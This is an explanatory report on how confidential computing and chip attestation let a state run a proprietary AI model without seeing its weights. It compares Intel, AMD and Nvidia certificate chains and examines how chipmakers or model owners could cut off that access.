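# Chipmakers' Attestation Keys and the Power to Cut Off AI Access

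## How a state can run a model without seeing its weights

Confidential computing lets someone run software on a computer whose operator cannot read or alter the data being processed. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor must decrypt the data to compute with it, and anyone who administers the machine can then copy it. To prevent this, chipmakers build in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that keeps code and data sealed from the machine's operator while they are in use. A chip with a TEE can also issue an attestation, a signed report of its hardware and the software it is running. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors (CPUs), and Nvidia builds them into the graphics processors (GPUs) that most large AI models run on.

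The data most worth protecting at an AI company is often its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying its developer and without the developer's safeguards. A TEE lets the company send encrypted weights to machines that somebody else owns. A model owner can therefore agree to let a host state run the model on machines the state holds, without letting the state see the weights.

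### The bargain

The host state wants access that nobody abroad can withdraw. *Europes cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant* (Berro and Ersen, November 2026) reported that European governments had begun to weigh this when awarding cloud contracts. Markus Noga, chief technology officer of the German hosting company IONOS, said the value lies in "not being subject to a kill switch". An executive at T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT arm, cited the International Criminal Court's temporary loss of Microsoft services and restrictions on the export of some AI models.

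*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how a model owner can keep the weights and architecture confidential without having to trust the users or whoever runs the hardware. The paper lists deployment on a customer's own premises as one use. It also cites a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND, whose top two levels cover thieves ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for models that need those levels. A host state with the machines in its own building belongs near the top of that scale.

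Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for models of this size. The weights therefore have to exist unencrypted inside a chip in the host's territory, and the owner needs good evidence about that chip before sending a key that can decrypt them.

A TEE directly serves the owner's wish for secrecy, but nothing in it serves the host's wish for permanence. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the company's guide to such systems, lists availability among the things its design does not protect. Any promise of lasting access has to come from how the parties arrange the keys and the checks around the TEE.

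### Signatures, certificates and revocation

Mike Bursell directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation. His *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* uses an example to explain why attestation is needed. Suppose you ask a man called Phil to run your program inside a TEE because you don't trust him to leave it alone. Phil says he has done so, but you can't rely on his word because you already distrust him. The evidence has to come from the chip, in a form Phil cannot fake.

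Hash functions and digital signatures make this possible. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the file gives a different fingerprint. A digital signature uses two linked numbers: a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder computes the signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the message, but nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key. In an attestation, the message includes the fingerprint of the software that the chip has loaded, and only the chip's protected circuitry can use the private key.

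A checker still has to know that the public key belongs to a genuine chip and not to a program of Phil's that imitates one. For this it relies on a certificate, a short file that links a public key to a named holder and is signed by an issuer. The issuer's own key may need a certificate from a higher issuer, and so on, forming a certificate chain. For the chips at issue here, the chipmaker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs one for the individual chip's key, and the chip's key signs the attestation. The checker must accept the chipmaker's root key, called the root of trust, without further proof.

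A checker who has the full certificate chain and the root's public key can verify an attestation without contacting the chipmaker. A signature made five years ago still matches its message. But only the chipmaker can sign new certificates, including for chips that left the factory without one.

Private keys sometimes leak, and researchers sometimes find flaws in chips, so issuers also need a way to revoke certificates. An issuer revokes a certificate by signing a statement that it should no longer be trusted, and issuers usually publish these statements as a list. The certificate's original signature remains mathematically valid, so revocation affects only checkers who consult the list and act on it.

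Besides the attestation, a checker needs signed data called collateral, which consists of the certificates, the revocation lists, the fingerprints of approved software, and data on which security patches a chip should have. Intel provides its part of the collateral through an online service. According to Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*, anyone may download the revocation lists and patch-level data, but requesting a chip's certificate requires a key that Intel gives to registered users.

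### One start-up, step by step

Two more roles complete the system. The verifier is the party or program that checks an attestation and decides whether to accept it. The key broker is the service that releases the key to the encrypted weights once the verifier accepts the machine. Before anything starts, the model owner encrypts the weights and lodges the key with the broker. The encrypted files can then cross any network and sit on ordinary disks in the host state's data centre. The designs from Nvidia and from Pattern Labs and Anthropic differ in detail but follow much the same course from there:

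1. The host's staff start a sealed virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the server. It contains a loader, a general-purpose program for decrypting and running models. The loader holds no secrets of its own.
2. The processor measures the software, meaning that it computes fingerprints of the loader and of the system software beneath it.
3. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys and requests an attestation. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, its own firmware version and the fresh public key. A random number from the verifier can go in as well, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
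4. The loader sends the report to the key broker, which hands it to the verifier. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the chipmaker's root, consults the revocation lists and patch data, and compares the measurements with those of the software that the owner has approved.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key with the loader's fresh public key and sends it back. The host's network carries this message, but only the loader has the private key that opens it.
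6. The loader decrypts the weights inside sealed memory, and the model begins to answer queries.

Once the model is running, it needs no further message from the broker unless the owner has added a recurring check. But when a machine restarts after a power cut, a software update or the replacement of a failed server, its sealed memory is empty and it has to go through the steps again.

The chipmaker's involvement in the fourth step varies widely. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes two Intel schemes. In the older one, the verifier sent each attestation to Intel's online service. In the newer one, verifiers run their own infrastructure and check signatures against collateral they have already collected. In Nvidia's design, the verifier can pass the evidence on to an online service run by Nvidia or Intel.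 A chipmaker takes part in every start-up if the verifier uses its online service, but need not be reachable if the verifier has already stored its collateral.

The host also has reason to check the loader. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the model owner alone builds it, the other parties cannot rule out hidden functions, and that the owner has the same problem if the host builds it. They prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the published source code itself and confirms that the result is identical. Their concern is leaks of data and weights, but a host state could also inspect that code for a timer or a remote shutdown command.

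### Why the GPU needs its own attestation

The CPU's report covers only the CPU and the software on it. Most of the model's arithmetic happens on GPUs, which are separate devices, so the weights have to cross a physical connection to reach them. If only the CPU were sealed, the host's engineers could record the weights in transit or read them out of the GPU with debugging functions such as memory dumps.

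The usual arrangement therefore uses two TEEs. The loader decrypts the weights inside the CPU's sealed memory, re-encrypts them for the GPU, and sends them over a protected channel to a GPU that has debugging disabled and can produce its own attestation. Nvidia pairs a TEE-equipped CPU with one of its own Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, and the software gathers evidence from the hardware before any key is sent.

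Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss two designs that need a TEE on only one of the two processors. In the first, a broker could release the key directly to the GPU's TEE, and the CPU would only relay encrypted data it cannot read. In the second, the CPU's TEE could take exclusive control of a GPU without one. They call this second design "not airtight" because the weights travel unencrypted between the CPU and GPU.

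The two-TEE arrangement makes the weights safer by sealing the GPU, but it also makes the host state depend on a second company. The proof relies on two certificate chains, one ending at Nvidia and the other at Intel or AMD. A strict verifier will reject the machine if either chain fails, so either company could invalidate the proof by withdrawing its support.

### Who can stop what

The host state controls the buildings, the power and the machines, so it can switch the model off or refuse to run it at any time. It cannot read the weights as long as the TEE is secure, and laboratory attacks have tested that security. Seizing the servers would gain the state nothing new, since the disks contain only encrypted files.

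The model owner controls the key and can refuse to release it at the next start-up, or remove the host's version of the loader from the list of approved software. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that an owner consider keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. They propose this to prevent theft, but it would also mean that a host state needs the owner's cooperation at each restart.

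The chipmaker controls the evidence on which release of the key to the weights depends, though it never has the key itself. It can revoke a chip's certificate, decline to certify a replacement, stop publishing fresh collateral, or stop answering verifiers that rely on its online service. These acts don't affect a machine that is already running until someone next checks its evidence.

The chipmaker's government has no keys and signs no certificates, so it has to give orders to a company that does. If the model owner is under the same government, it is more direct to order the owner. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers after a US directive barred foreign nationals from using them (The National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

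When a machine restarts and no key arrives, the host may be unable to tell whether the owner or the chipmaker has refused, but the remedies differ. A host state can negotiate with the owner over the key. For instance, they might agree to lodge it with a neutral broker under a standing rule to release it to any machine that passes attestation. They might even run the key service inside a TEE on the host's soil. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this option, but they note that some current TEEs lack the permanent sealed storage it needs, so the service might have to run continuously and hold its keys in memory. Both plans limit the owner's discretion but leave the chipmaker's intact, because a machine still passes attestation only if the chipmaker's signatures check out.

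The chipmaker's power is limited because it works through the verifier. An owner that wants to keep serving the host could tell its verifier to accept a machine despite a revocation or an out-of-date list. This is mathematically possible, but the owner would be risking its own weights. Cutoff power is the ability of one party, acting alone, to stop a host state from using a model it was promised. The chipmaker therefore has the most cutoff power when the verifier cannot overrule it. A neutral broker bound by a fixed rule may be in that position, so a stricter rule that protects the host from the owner changing its mind can also make the host's access depend more on the chipmaker's decisions.

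### Gemini on a customer's own server

Google already sells a version of this arrangement. Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud puts Google's proprietary models in customers' own data centres. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that confidential virtual machines and Intel's remote attestation protect both the model weights and the customer's prompts. Google named three Singapore government agencies among the early customers.

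The connected version runs on one configuration, a Dell server with two Intel Xeon CPUs and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, according to Google Cloud's *how it works*. It lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, though Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, announced previews of newer Flash models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The customer buys and maintains the hardware. Google supplies and manages the software and sends a technician to install it.

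Google can still cut off this access. The server needs a constant internet connection for a heartbeat, a recurring exchange with Google that keeps the attestation current. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. Google Cloud describes this check but not how the key to the weights reaches the server. The heartbeat alone lets Google, as model owner, stop the model within about half an hour, and a cut cable would also stop it.

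Under Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, the customer must also subscribe to Intel's certification service, give Google the resulting access keys, and open its firewall to an Intel address for attestation. The firewall list has no entry for Nvidia, so any check of the GPUs' reports presumably runs through Google's servers or on the machine itself.

Google also sells an air-gapped version, which runs on Google-supplied hardware with no outside connection. It became generally available in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Heartbeats cannot cross an air gap, so Google has evidently accepted some deployments that it cannot switch off over a network. Neither Google's launch announcement nor Sambi's later post covers how such a machine passes attestation or obtains a key after a restart.

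A third product comes closer to what European governments have been asking for. 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, reported in November that Google plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners operate. Those partners could run the system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and could block Google's updates. Google has given no launch date for Gemini on the service. The 12-month figure is a specification for the cloud platform. How long a sealed model could keep restarting would depend on how long its verifier accepted stored certificates and revocation lists.

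## What the chipmakers' specifications require

To restart a sealed model without outside help, a host state needs stored evidence as well as stored weights, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia set expiry dates on that evidence. Certificates for the chips last seven years or more, but Intel's data on security patches commonly expires after 30 days, and in Nvidia's published example a confirmation that a certificate is still valid lasts 24 hours. The host can store most of these items, and a verifier can ignore some of the expiry dates. How long a host can keep restarting the model without outside help therefore depends on the verifier's rules as well as the chipmakers' expiry dates.

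### Intel's chain

Intel's TEE for virtual machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). For its signatures, TDX relies on an older Intel technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which seals small parts of a program in compartments that Intel calls enclaves. The certificates for a TDX server therefore still have SGX in their names. Intel (2020) sets out the certificates and their lifetimes in a specification, and the full chain runs as follows:

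1. Intel's root key signs its own certificate, which runs to the end of 2049.
2. The root key signs two intermediate certificates, each valid for about 15 years. One intermediate key certifies servers with a single processor, and the other certifies servers with several.
3. The intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual server, valid for about seven years.
4. On the server, an enclave from Intel uses the server's private key to vouch for an attestation key that a second enclave has created.
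5. The second enclave signs the attestation with that attestation key.

The two enclaves do this without contacting Intel. But the host cannot substitute its own software, because only enclaves signed by Intel can use the server's private key, as Intel explains in the design guide for its certificate caching service.

Each server certificate certifies a server at one patch level. To prove that it has installed a later security update, the server needs another certificate, which only Intel can sign. Intel (2023) therefore lists fetching new server certificates from its online service as a step in a security update.

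Servers with several processors also depend on Intel because their owner obtains certificates by sending Intel a manifest that identifies the whole machine. Any processor added later also goes through Intel's registration service. This applies to the Dell server that Google specifies for Gemini, which has two Xeon processors.

### Intel's 30-day data

Besides the server's certificate, Intel signs and publishes three kinds of collateral:

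- **Patch-level data.** For each processor model, a file lists the patch levels that Intel considers current or out of date.
- **Enclave identities.** These files describe Intel's genuine signing enclaves, so that a verifier can recognise an imitation. TDX has its own version.
- **Revocation lists.** The root key and the two intermediate keys each have a list of the certificates they have revoked.

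The patch-level data and enclave identities commonly expire after 30 days. Each revocation list includes the date of its next update, but Intel's specification does not set the interval between updates.

Intel also supplies software for storing all this, the Provisioning Certificate Caching Service. A data centre runs it on its own network, and servers request collateral from it instead of from Intel. In "lazy" mode, the cache contacts Intel whenever it lacks something. In other modes it returns an error, so the operator has to fill it beforehand. The first time a server appears, the cache downloads every certificate Intel has for that machine and can later pick the best match by itself. Intel says the service is meant to allow attestation without depending on Intel's own services. However, the cache cannot renew an expired file, because Intel's signature covers the expiry date.

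New patch-level data matters most after a TCB recovery, Intel's process of patching a flaw and then marking unpatched machines as out of date. Verifiers can request the data from the "early" channel, which usually has it on the day Intel discloses the flaw, or from the "standard" channel, which has it about six to eight weeks later unless Intel delays it further.

An operator can extend the time it has to patch its servers before they count as out of date. Intel describes how to download the old data the day before the new data appears and keep it in the cache until it expires, typically 30 days later. Together with the standard delay, this gives the operator about 10 to 12 weeks from disclosure. The method works only if the verifier uses the operator's cache. A model owner's verifier that fetches its own data from Intel would get the new data sooner.

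### Accepting expired collateral

A server can fail a check against stored data either because the data is current and shows that the server lacks a patch, or because the data has expired. Intel's verification library, the code that checks an attestation, reports these two conditions separately and leaves its user to decide whether to accept the server.

The library returns an expiry value that is zero while the collateral is in date and nonzero afterwards. The verifier's own program can ignore this value, and Intel suggests doing so where a service provider wants a grace period longer than the life of the collateral. The mechanism would not stop a verifier from accepting the same file a year later. The library also returns the date of the server's patch level, so a verifier can write a more exact rule, such as accepting servers whose last security update is less than six months old.

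This is a deliberate change from Intel's older scheme, whose online service applied one grace period to everyone. Some software companies wanted a longer period and others wanted a shorter one or none, so the newer scheme lets the party relying on the attestation make its own rule.

The 30-day limit on Intel's collateral binds only a verifier that enforces it. A verifier that doesn't is less safe, because it will miss any flaws or revocations Intel has announced since the collateral's date. Many model owners will want the limit enforced. Nvidia publishes a reference design for running proprietary models on other people's machines, and its *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires attestation to fail before the key broker releases anything if collateral is expired or missing. A host state relying on stored Intel data would have to agree on a different rule with the model owner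 in advance.

### AMD's chain

AMD's TEE for virtual machines is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Its certificate chain is shorter than Intel's because the chip's certified key signs the attestation directly. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each product line has its own root key, which signs an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate key signs the certificate for the individual chip. The root and intermediate certificates last 25 years, and the chip's certificate lasts seven.

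The chip's key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. "Versioned" means the key belongs to one chip running one set of firmware versions, so a firmware update with a new security level creates a new key, which requires a new certificate.

AMD's key distribution service, a public web server, creates these certificates on request instead of storing them. The request is a web address containing the chip's identifier and its patch levels. AMD mentions a limit on how often a client may repeat a request, but no registration or access key like the one Intel requires. The server also provides the root and intermediate certificates and a revocation list for each product line.

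A host can keep these files after downloading them. The seven years run from the date of issue, so a chip certificate that a host fetches in January 2027 stays valid until January 2034. AMD's specification describes no counterpart to Intel's 30-day patch-level file. The chip's certificate contains the patch levels, and a verifier can compare them with the minimum the model owner has chosen.

AMD also lets a customer request certificates for patch levels higher than those of any released firmware, store them, and install the firmware later without waiting for AMD. This would be valuable to a host state that fears losing access to AMD's server, but the specification is inconsistent about how far ahead a customer can go. The section on fetching ahead allows any value within the legal range, which runs to 127 for most components and 255 for microcode, the low-level code inside the processor.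 The description of the web interface, however, lists an error for any value above "the latest" level for that component. AMD may mean the latest level it has defined, including levels for firmware it has not yet released. In that case, a host could prepare for the next update but not for many years of updates.

A standard revocation list identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, but AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, so a list cannot single out one chip. AMD's certificate format also permits the root key, but not the intermediate key, to sign revocation lists, so a list can sensibly name only intermediate certificates. Revoking an intermediate certificate would withdraw trust from every chip below it, across all customers for that product line. AMD could still act against a single host by declining to issue new certificates for its chips. A verifier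 could also block one chip by its identifier, but that would be the verifier's decision.

### AMD's key for cloud providers

AMD offers an alternative, described in its *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), in which the certificate names a cloud provider instead of a chip. AMD's service has a secret 256-bit seed for each pairing of an enrolled provider and a product line, and derives further key material from that seed. The provider obtains this material from AMD and loads it into its processors. The resulting signing key is specific to that provider and patch level, and machines across the provider's fleet can share it.

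The root and intermediate certificates last 25 years and the provider's certificate lasts seven, the same lifetimes as in the ordinary chain. The intermediate key and the revocation list are different. Providers' certificates also have the serial number zero, so the list cannot single out one provider, just as the ordinary list cannot single out one chip.

A local cloud company running the machines for a host state could enrol and use this key, but it would then also depend on AMD to recognise it as a provider and supply the key material. A host with its own servers can avoid this added dependence by using the key built into each chip, as long as the verifier accepts it.

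### Nvidia's chain

According to its white paper on confidential computing with the H100, Nvidia burns a private identity key into fuses on each GPU in the factory, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key. The GPU signs attestations with a different key, which it generates at each full reset, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for that key. One or more intermediate certificates link the identity key to Nvidia's root certificate.

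The complete chain contains five certificates, and Nvidia's checking software rejects a GPU that supplies any other number. The host can read the chain from the GPU, so the buyer does not need to request a certificate after purchase. The chain also does not expire in any practical sense. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published from a combined check of an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs, the date on the GPUs' certificate chain is 31 December 9999.

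A permanent certificate makes later checks more important, because Nvidia can't wait for it to expire if something goes wrong. Nvidia runs three online services for these checks.

The first is a status service that uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Unlike a revocation list, which covers many certificates, an OCSP query checks one certificate and returns a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown. In the example in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the server produced an answer on 11 September 2024 and set the next update for the following day. The server's own signing certificate was valid for three years, until October 2026, so Nvidia also has to renew the key that signs these answers.

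Some status answers cannot be stored and reused. A verifier may put a fresh random number in its query and require the same number in the reply, which prevents anyone from replaying an old "good" answer after a revocation. Intel's sample result includes a successful check of this kind. A verifier that requires the match has to reach Nvidia, or somebody with Nvidia's signing key, every time it checks a GPU.

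The second service publishes reference integrity manifests, signed files that contain the correct measurements for each version of the GPU's driver and firmware. Manifests are easier to keep than status answers because the server sends no caching instructions and the client decides how long to keep them, according to *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page at the IETF, the internet standards body. But Nvidia signs manifests with certificates that expire. In Intel's sample result from June 2026, the expiry dates were in October 2027 for the firmware and December 2027 for the driver.

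The third is the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, an online verifier that does all these checks itself and returns a signed result. According to Nvidia's set-up instructions for Trustee, an open-source program that combines a verifier and a key broker, Trustee sends GPU evidence to this service by default.

Intel's online verifier, Intel Trust Authority, does the same when it checks a processor and GPUs together. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's verifier returns an error and issues no result for the processor or the GPUs. Customers who don't supply an access key for Nvidia's service have no guarantee of availability.

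Nvidia also controls the firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A host that found a flaw could not write and install its own fix.

### What the "local" verifier still needs

Nvidia offers a local verifier, a program that the host or the model owner can run instead of calling Nvidia's remote verification service. The program collects the GPU's evidence and compares the measurements itself, but it still calls two Nvidia cloud services, one for the manifests and one for certificate status. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes these calls, and its example code passes the program the addresses of both services. Intel Trust Authority can also use a local verifier, and Intel states that it still relies on Nvidia for manifests and certificate status.

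Nvidia's *Integration Options* gives a different impression. It recommends the local verifier for air-gapped environments and promises "zero network dependencies after initial setup", but a table on the same page rates the verifier's network dependence as medium. The technical pages are more specific and agree with Intel's account, so they are the safer guide to how the standard program behaves.

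A determined operator can reduce this dependence somewhat. According to Nvidia's troubleshooting advice, users of the local tool can point it to a manifest file on their own disk, though they would still depend on the live status check. In the H100 white paper, Nvidia said it would provide options for air-gapped sites and warned that stored revocation data might be out of date. A model owner could write a verifier that accepts an old status answer, just as the owner could ignore Intel's expiry date.

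### Trust Outpost

Nvidia's own product for isolated sites, Trust Outpost, runs on the customer's premises and stores manifests and status answers. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems and for customers with strict data sovereignty rules. Trust Outpost therefore comes closest to what a host state would want, but access requires an agreement with Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, the customer also needs an attestation subscription to download the software and an account key to authenticate it with Nvidia's services.

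Nvidia rates Trust Outpost's network dependence as "none" in its comparison of options. This can be true only between refreshes, because the cached status answers and manifests all come from Nvidia. If the answers last a day, as in Nvidia's example, an isolated site must either bring in new ones daily or use a verifier that accepts expired ones. Nvidia's public description doesn't give a refresh interval for such sites.

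The licence covers all commercial use of Nvidia's confidential computing software, including Trust Outpost, under the product terms from Nvidia (2026), last modified in September. It is paid, fixed-term and non-transferable. Development use is free. A customer that caches Nvidia's output while providing a service to others must leave the output unaltered, publish how often it refreshes the cache, and promptly tell its users about any revocation. A local company running machines for a host state would therefore breach its contract if it hid a revocation from its users, even if its software still accepted the GPUs.

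The terms also allow Nvidia to collect network addresses and certificates that identify individual GPUs. A customer that uses the online services gives Nvidia information about which chips are in use and where requests come from. Nvidia could not easily get this information from sales records alone if the GPUs had changed owners.

### When Nvidia revokes a device

The consequences depend on which certificate Nvidia revokes. If it belongs to a manifest, that version of the driver or firmware can no longer pass attestation, and the user must switch to another version. If it belongs to the GPU's chain, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and "obtain a replacement". The guide lists no other remedy. For a host state, the replacement would be another Nvidia GPU, whose certificate chain would also end at Nvidia.

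A check can fail without Nvidia revoking anything. Its remote service has separate error codes for a revoked certificate, a certificate of unknown status, a manifest it cannot find and a failure to reach the status service. In each case it returns the error with no claims about the GPU, so a verifier has no basis for releasing the key.

### When attestation happens again

These dates matter only when somebody checks them. Intel's and AMD's certificate specifications set no interval for repeating attestation, and Nvidia's documents describe it mainly at start-up. The sequence in Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of the reference design for proprietary models, ends when the model starts taking queries, so it includes no later attestation.

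The GPU follows a similar order. Its driver sets up an encrypted session, then attestation takes place, and programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. The driver records this in a setting that Nvidia calls the ready-state. Nvidia (2025) warns operators against turning this setting off, because the driver will then fail to load and they will have to reset the virtual machine.

A similar problem can arise by accident. If the driver shuts down because no program is using the GPU, the session keys are lost, and the GPU will not start another session until a reset has wiped its memory. The reset also returns the GPU to the start of the sequence, before attestation. Nvidia therefore tells operators to keep the driver loaded.

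Nvidia says operators should prepare for events including restarts, GPU resets and moves to another machine. Some changes also need the model owner's approval. Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets an operator relaunch or replace a virtual machine in an emergency, but if this changes any software that the chip measures, the broker stops releasing keys until somebody reviews and registers the new measurements.

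A model owner can also demand attestation while the model is running. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, write that attestation can happen at launch and periodically afterwards, at a frequency set by policy. Nvidia's deployment guide for Intel systems also leaves the frequency of GPU checks to policy. Google's heartbeat for Gemini is one such policy.

The host state and the model owner can thus negotiate the interval between checks. If they agree to check only at start-up, the risk from an expired file or a revocation arises at the next restart. With periodic checks, the shortest-lived item that the verifier enforces sets the limit.

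The table compares the three chipmakers' rules.

| | Intel | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the chain | One root certificate, valid to the end of 2049 | A root certificate for each product line, valid for 25 years | Nvidia's root, at the top of a five-certificate chain |
| Intermediate certificates | About 15 years | 25 years | Part of the GPU's chain |
| Certificate for the machine | About 7 years, for one server at one patch level | 7 years, for one chip at one patch level; AMD creates it on request | No practical expiry (year 9999 in Intel's sample); the GPU certifies its own attestation key |
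| Other signed data | Patch-level data and enclave identities, commonly 30 days | None in AMD's certificate specifications | Driver and firmware manifests, with certificates running to late 2027 in Intel's sample |
| Revocation data | Three lists; interval not fixed | A list for each product line; interval not fixed | Live status answers, 24 hours in Nvidia's example |
| Smallest target of a revocation | One server's certificate | All chips under one intermediate certificate | One GPU, or one driver or firmware version |
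| What the host can store | Everything, using Intel's caching software | Everything, including some certificates for future patch levels | Manifests; status answers too, with Trust Outpost |
| Permission needed | Registration, to request server certificates | None for chip certificates; enrolment for the cloud-provider key | Paid licence for commercial use; a separate agreement for Trust Outpost |
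| What only the vendor can supply later | Certificates for new patch levels and fresh 30-day data | Certificates for new patch levels and new revocation lists | Fresh status answers, and manifests for new drivers and firmware |

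## What would stop if a chipmaker refused to cooperate

If a chipmaker refused to cooperate, the host state's servers could still run any software that needs no attestation, including AI models whose weights are public. The host would lose only the sealed model, and only when a machine next had to pass a verifier's check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Jia et al., 2026) describes a harsher design, in which a chip slows down or halts unless a regulator periodically renews its licence. With attestation, the verifier enforces the refusal instead of the chip, so the damage depends heavily on the verifier's rules.

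### Six ways to refuse

The table lists the main levers. It assumes that the verifier follows the chipmaker's published rules unless its operator changes them.

| Lever | What stops | How soon | Can the verifier override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke certificates | Key release to the machines, or the driver and firmware versions, that the revocation covers | At the first check after the verifier receives the new list or status answer | Yes, by ignoring the revocation, which exposes the weights if the cause is real |
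| Let collateral lapse | Key release to every machine whose verifier enforces the dates | After about a day for Nvidia's status answers; commonly up to 30 days for Intel's patch-level data | Yes, by accepting expired files |
| Refuse to certify new machines | Expansion, and some repairs and firmware updates | At the next purchase, repair or update that needs a certificate | Not safely, because nothing proves that the chip is genuine |
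| Withhold patches | Nothing at first | When the verifier next demands a newer patch level | Yes, by accepting the old level and its known flaws |
| Close an online service or an account | Every check that uses the service | At the next check | Yes, by switching to another verifier with stored collateral, if somebody has prepared one |
| Refuse replacement hardware | Capacity, as parts fail | Over months and years | No |

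Some of these measures are hard to apply to just one country. Intel publishes the same patch-level data file for every server with a given processor model. If Intel blocked one host from downloading it, a data centre elsewhere could pass on a copy, and Intel's signature would still be valid. Hosts can get Intel's and AMD's revocation lists the same way. To make this data expire for one host, either company would have to stop publishing it for everyone. Nvidia can be more selective, because each of its status responses covers one certificate. It could stop responding for one host's GPUs and continue serving other customers.

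Intel and AMD can also choose which machines to certify, since each certificate belongs to one server or chip. Intel could cancel the subscription that a host needs to request certificates, but a host that already has its servers' certificates can keep running those servers. Intel could still block an upgrade, and probably the replacement of a failed processor, because added processors go through its registration service. Nvidia cannot withhold certificates from GPUs it has already sold, because they leave the factory with their certificates.

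A host may need new software even when there is no flaw to fix. Some Nvidia GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel and keep working. According to an Nvidia advisory, this repair changes measurements that attestation checks, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change. The GPU then fails attestation although nobody has tampered with it. A host without access to newer drivers could lose the use of a working GPU.

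A chipmaker could most easily cut off a customer by closing its account. Nvidia gave notice that its attestation services would require an account key from 15 August 2025, which would make it easy to shut out a single customer. In June 2026, Intel still described the key for Nvidia's remote verification service as optional, though strongly recommended. A host can prepare for this by arranging a second verifier, but the model owner has to agree to accept that verifier's results.

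### An illustration with 1,000 servers

Suppose a host state runs a sealed model on 1,000 servers. Each server restarts at random, on average once every 60 days, and must then attest again to get the key. Nobody rechecks a server while it is running, and no server keeps a copy of the key. On day zero the chipmaker refuses to cooperate and the verifier complies, so any server that restarts after that can't get the key. These numbers are illustrative.

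If a server is equally likely to restart at any moment, however long it has been running, the share still running after *t* days is e^(−t/60). That is 61% after 30 days, 22% after 90 and 5% after 180. Half the servers have stopped by day 42. The last of the 1,000 servers stops after about 450 days on average. A few users could therefore keep the model for more than a year, while most would lose it within two months.

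Changing the assumptions changes the outcome a great deal, as the number of servers still running shows:

| Assumption | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 607 | 223 | 50 | 2 |
| Host postpones restarts to one in 180 days on average | 846 | 607 | 368 | 132 |
| Verifier accepts stored collateral until it expires on day 30 | 1,000 | 368 | 82 | 4 |
| Verifier accepts old collateral without limit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
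| Verifier re-attests every server daily | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the host's most obvious response. Once the host knew that a restarted server would not come back, it would postpone every update and reboot it could. This would keep the servers running longer, but without security fixes that need a restart.

In the fourth row, the refusal stops nothing, and the host loses servers only to hardware faults. If the chipmaker only stops publishing, the verifier just needs to accept old collateral. If the chipmaker issues a revocation, the verifier must also keep using a revocation list or status answer from before the revocation.

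With daily checks, a refusal takes effect in hours rather than months. If the verifier needs a live answer from the chipmaker, all 1,000 servers stop within a day. If it can reuse an answer for 24 hours, a server that passed just before the last answer expired could run for almost two days after the refusal. Model owners have good reasons to want frequent checks, which limit how long a compromised machine can keep running. But frequent checks also leave the host much less time to negotiate or find a substitute.

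The formula treats restarts as independent, so it overstates how well the host would fare. A power cut at a single site could stop every server there at once. Large models also often run across several servers. If each copy of the model needed four servers, and the restart of any one of them stopped the copy, only 14% of the copies (34 out of 250) would still be running after 30 days. Software could keep more copies running by regrouping the surviving servers, but only if those servers could rebuild the missing part of the model from what remained in sealed memory.

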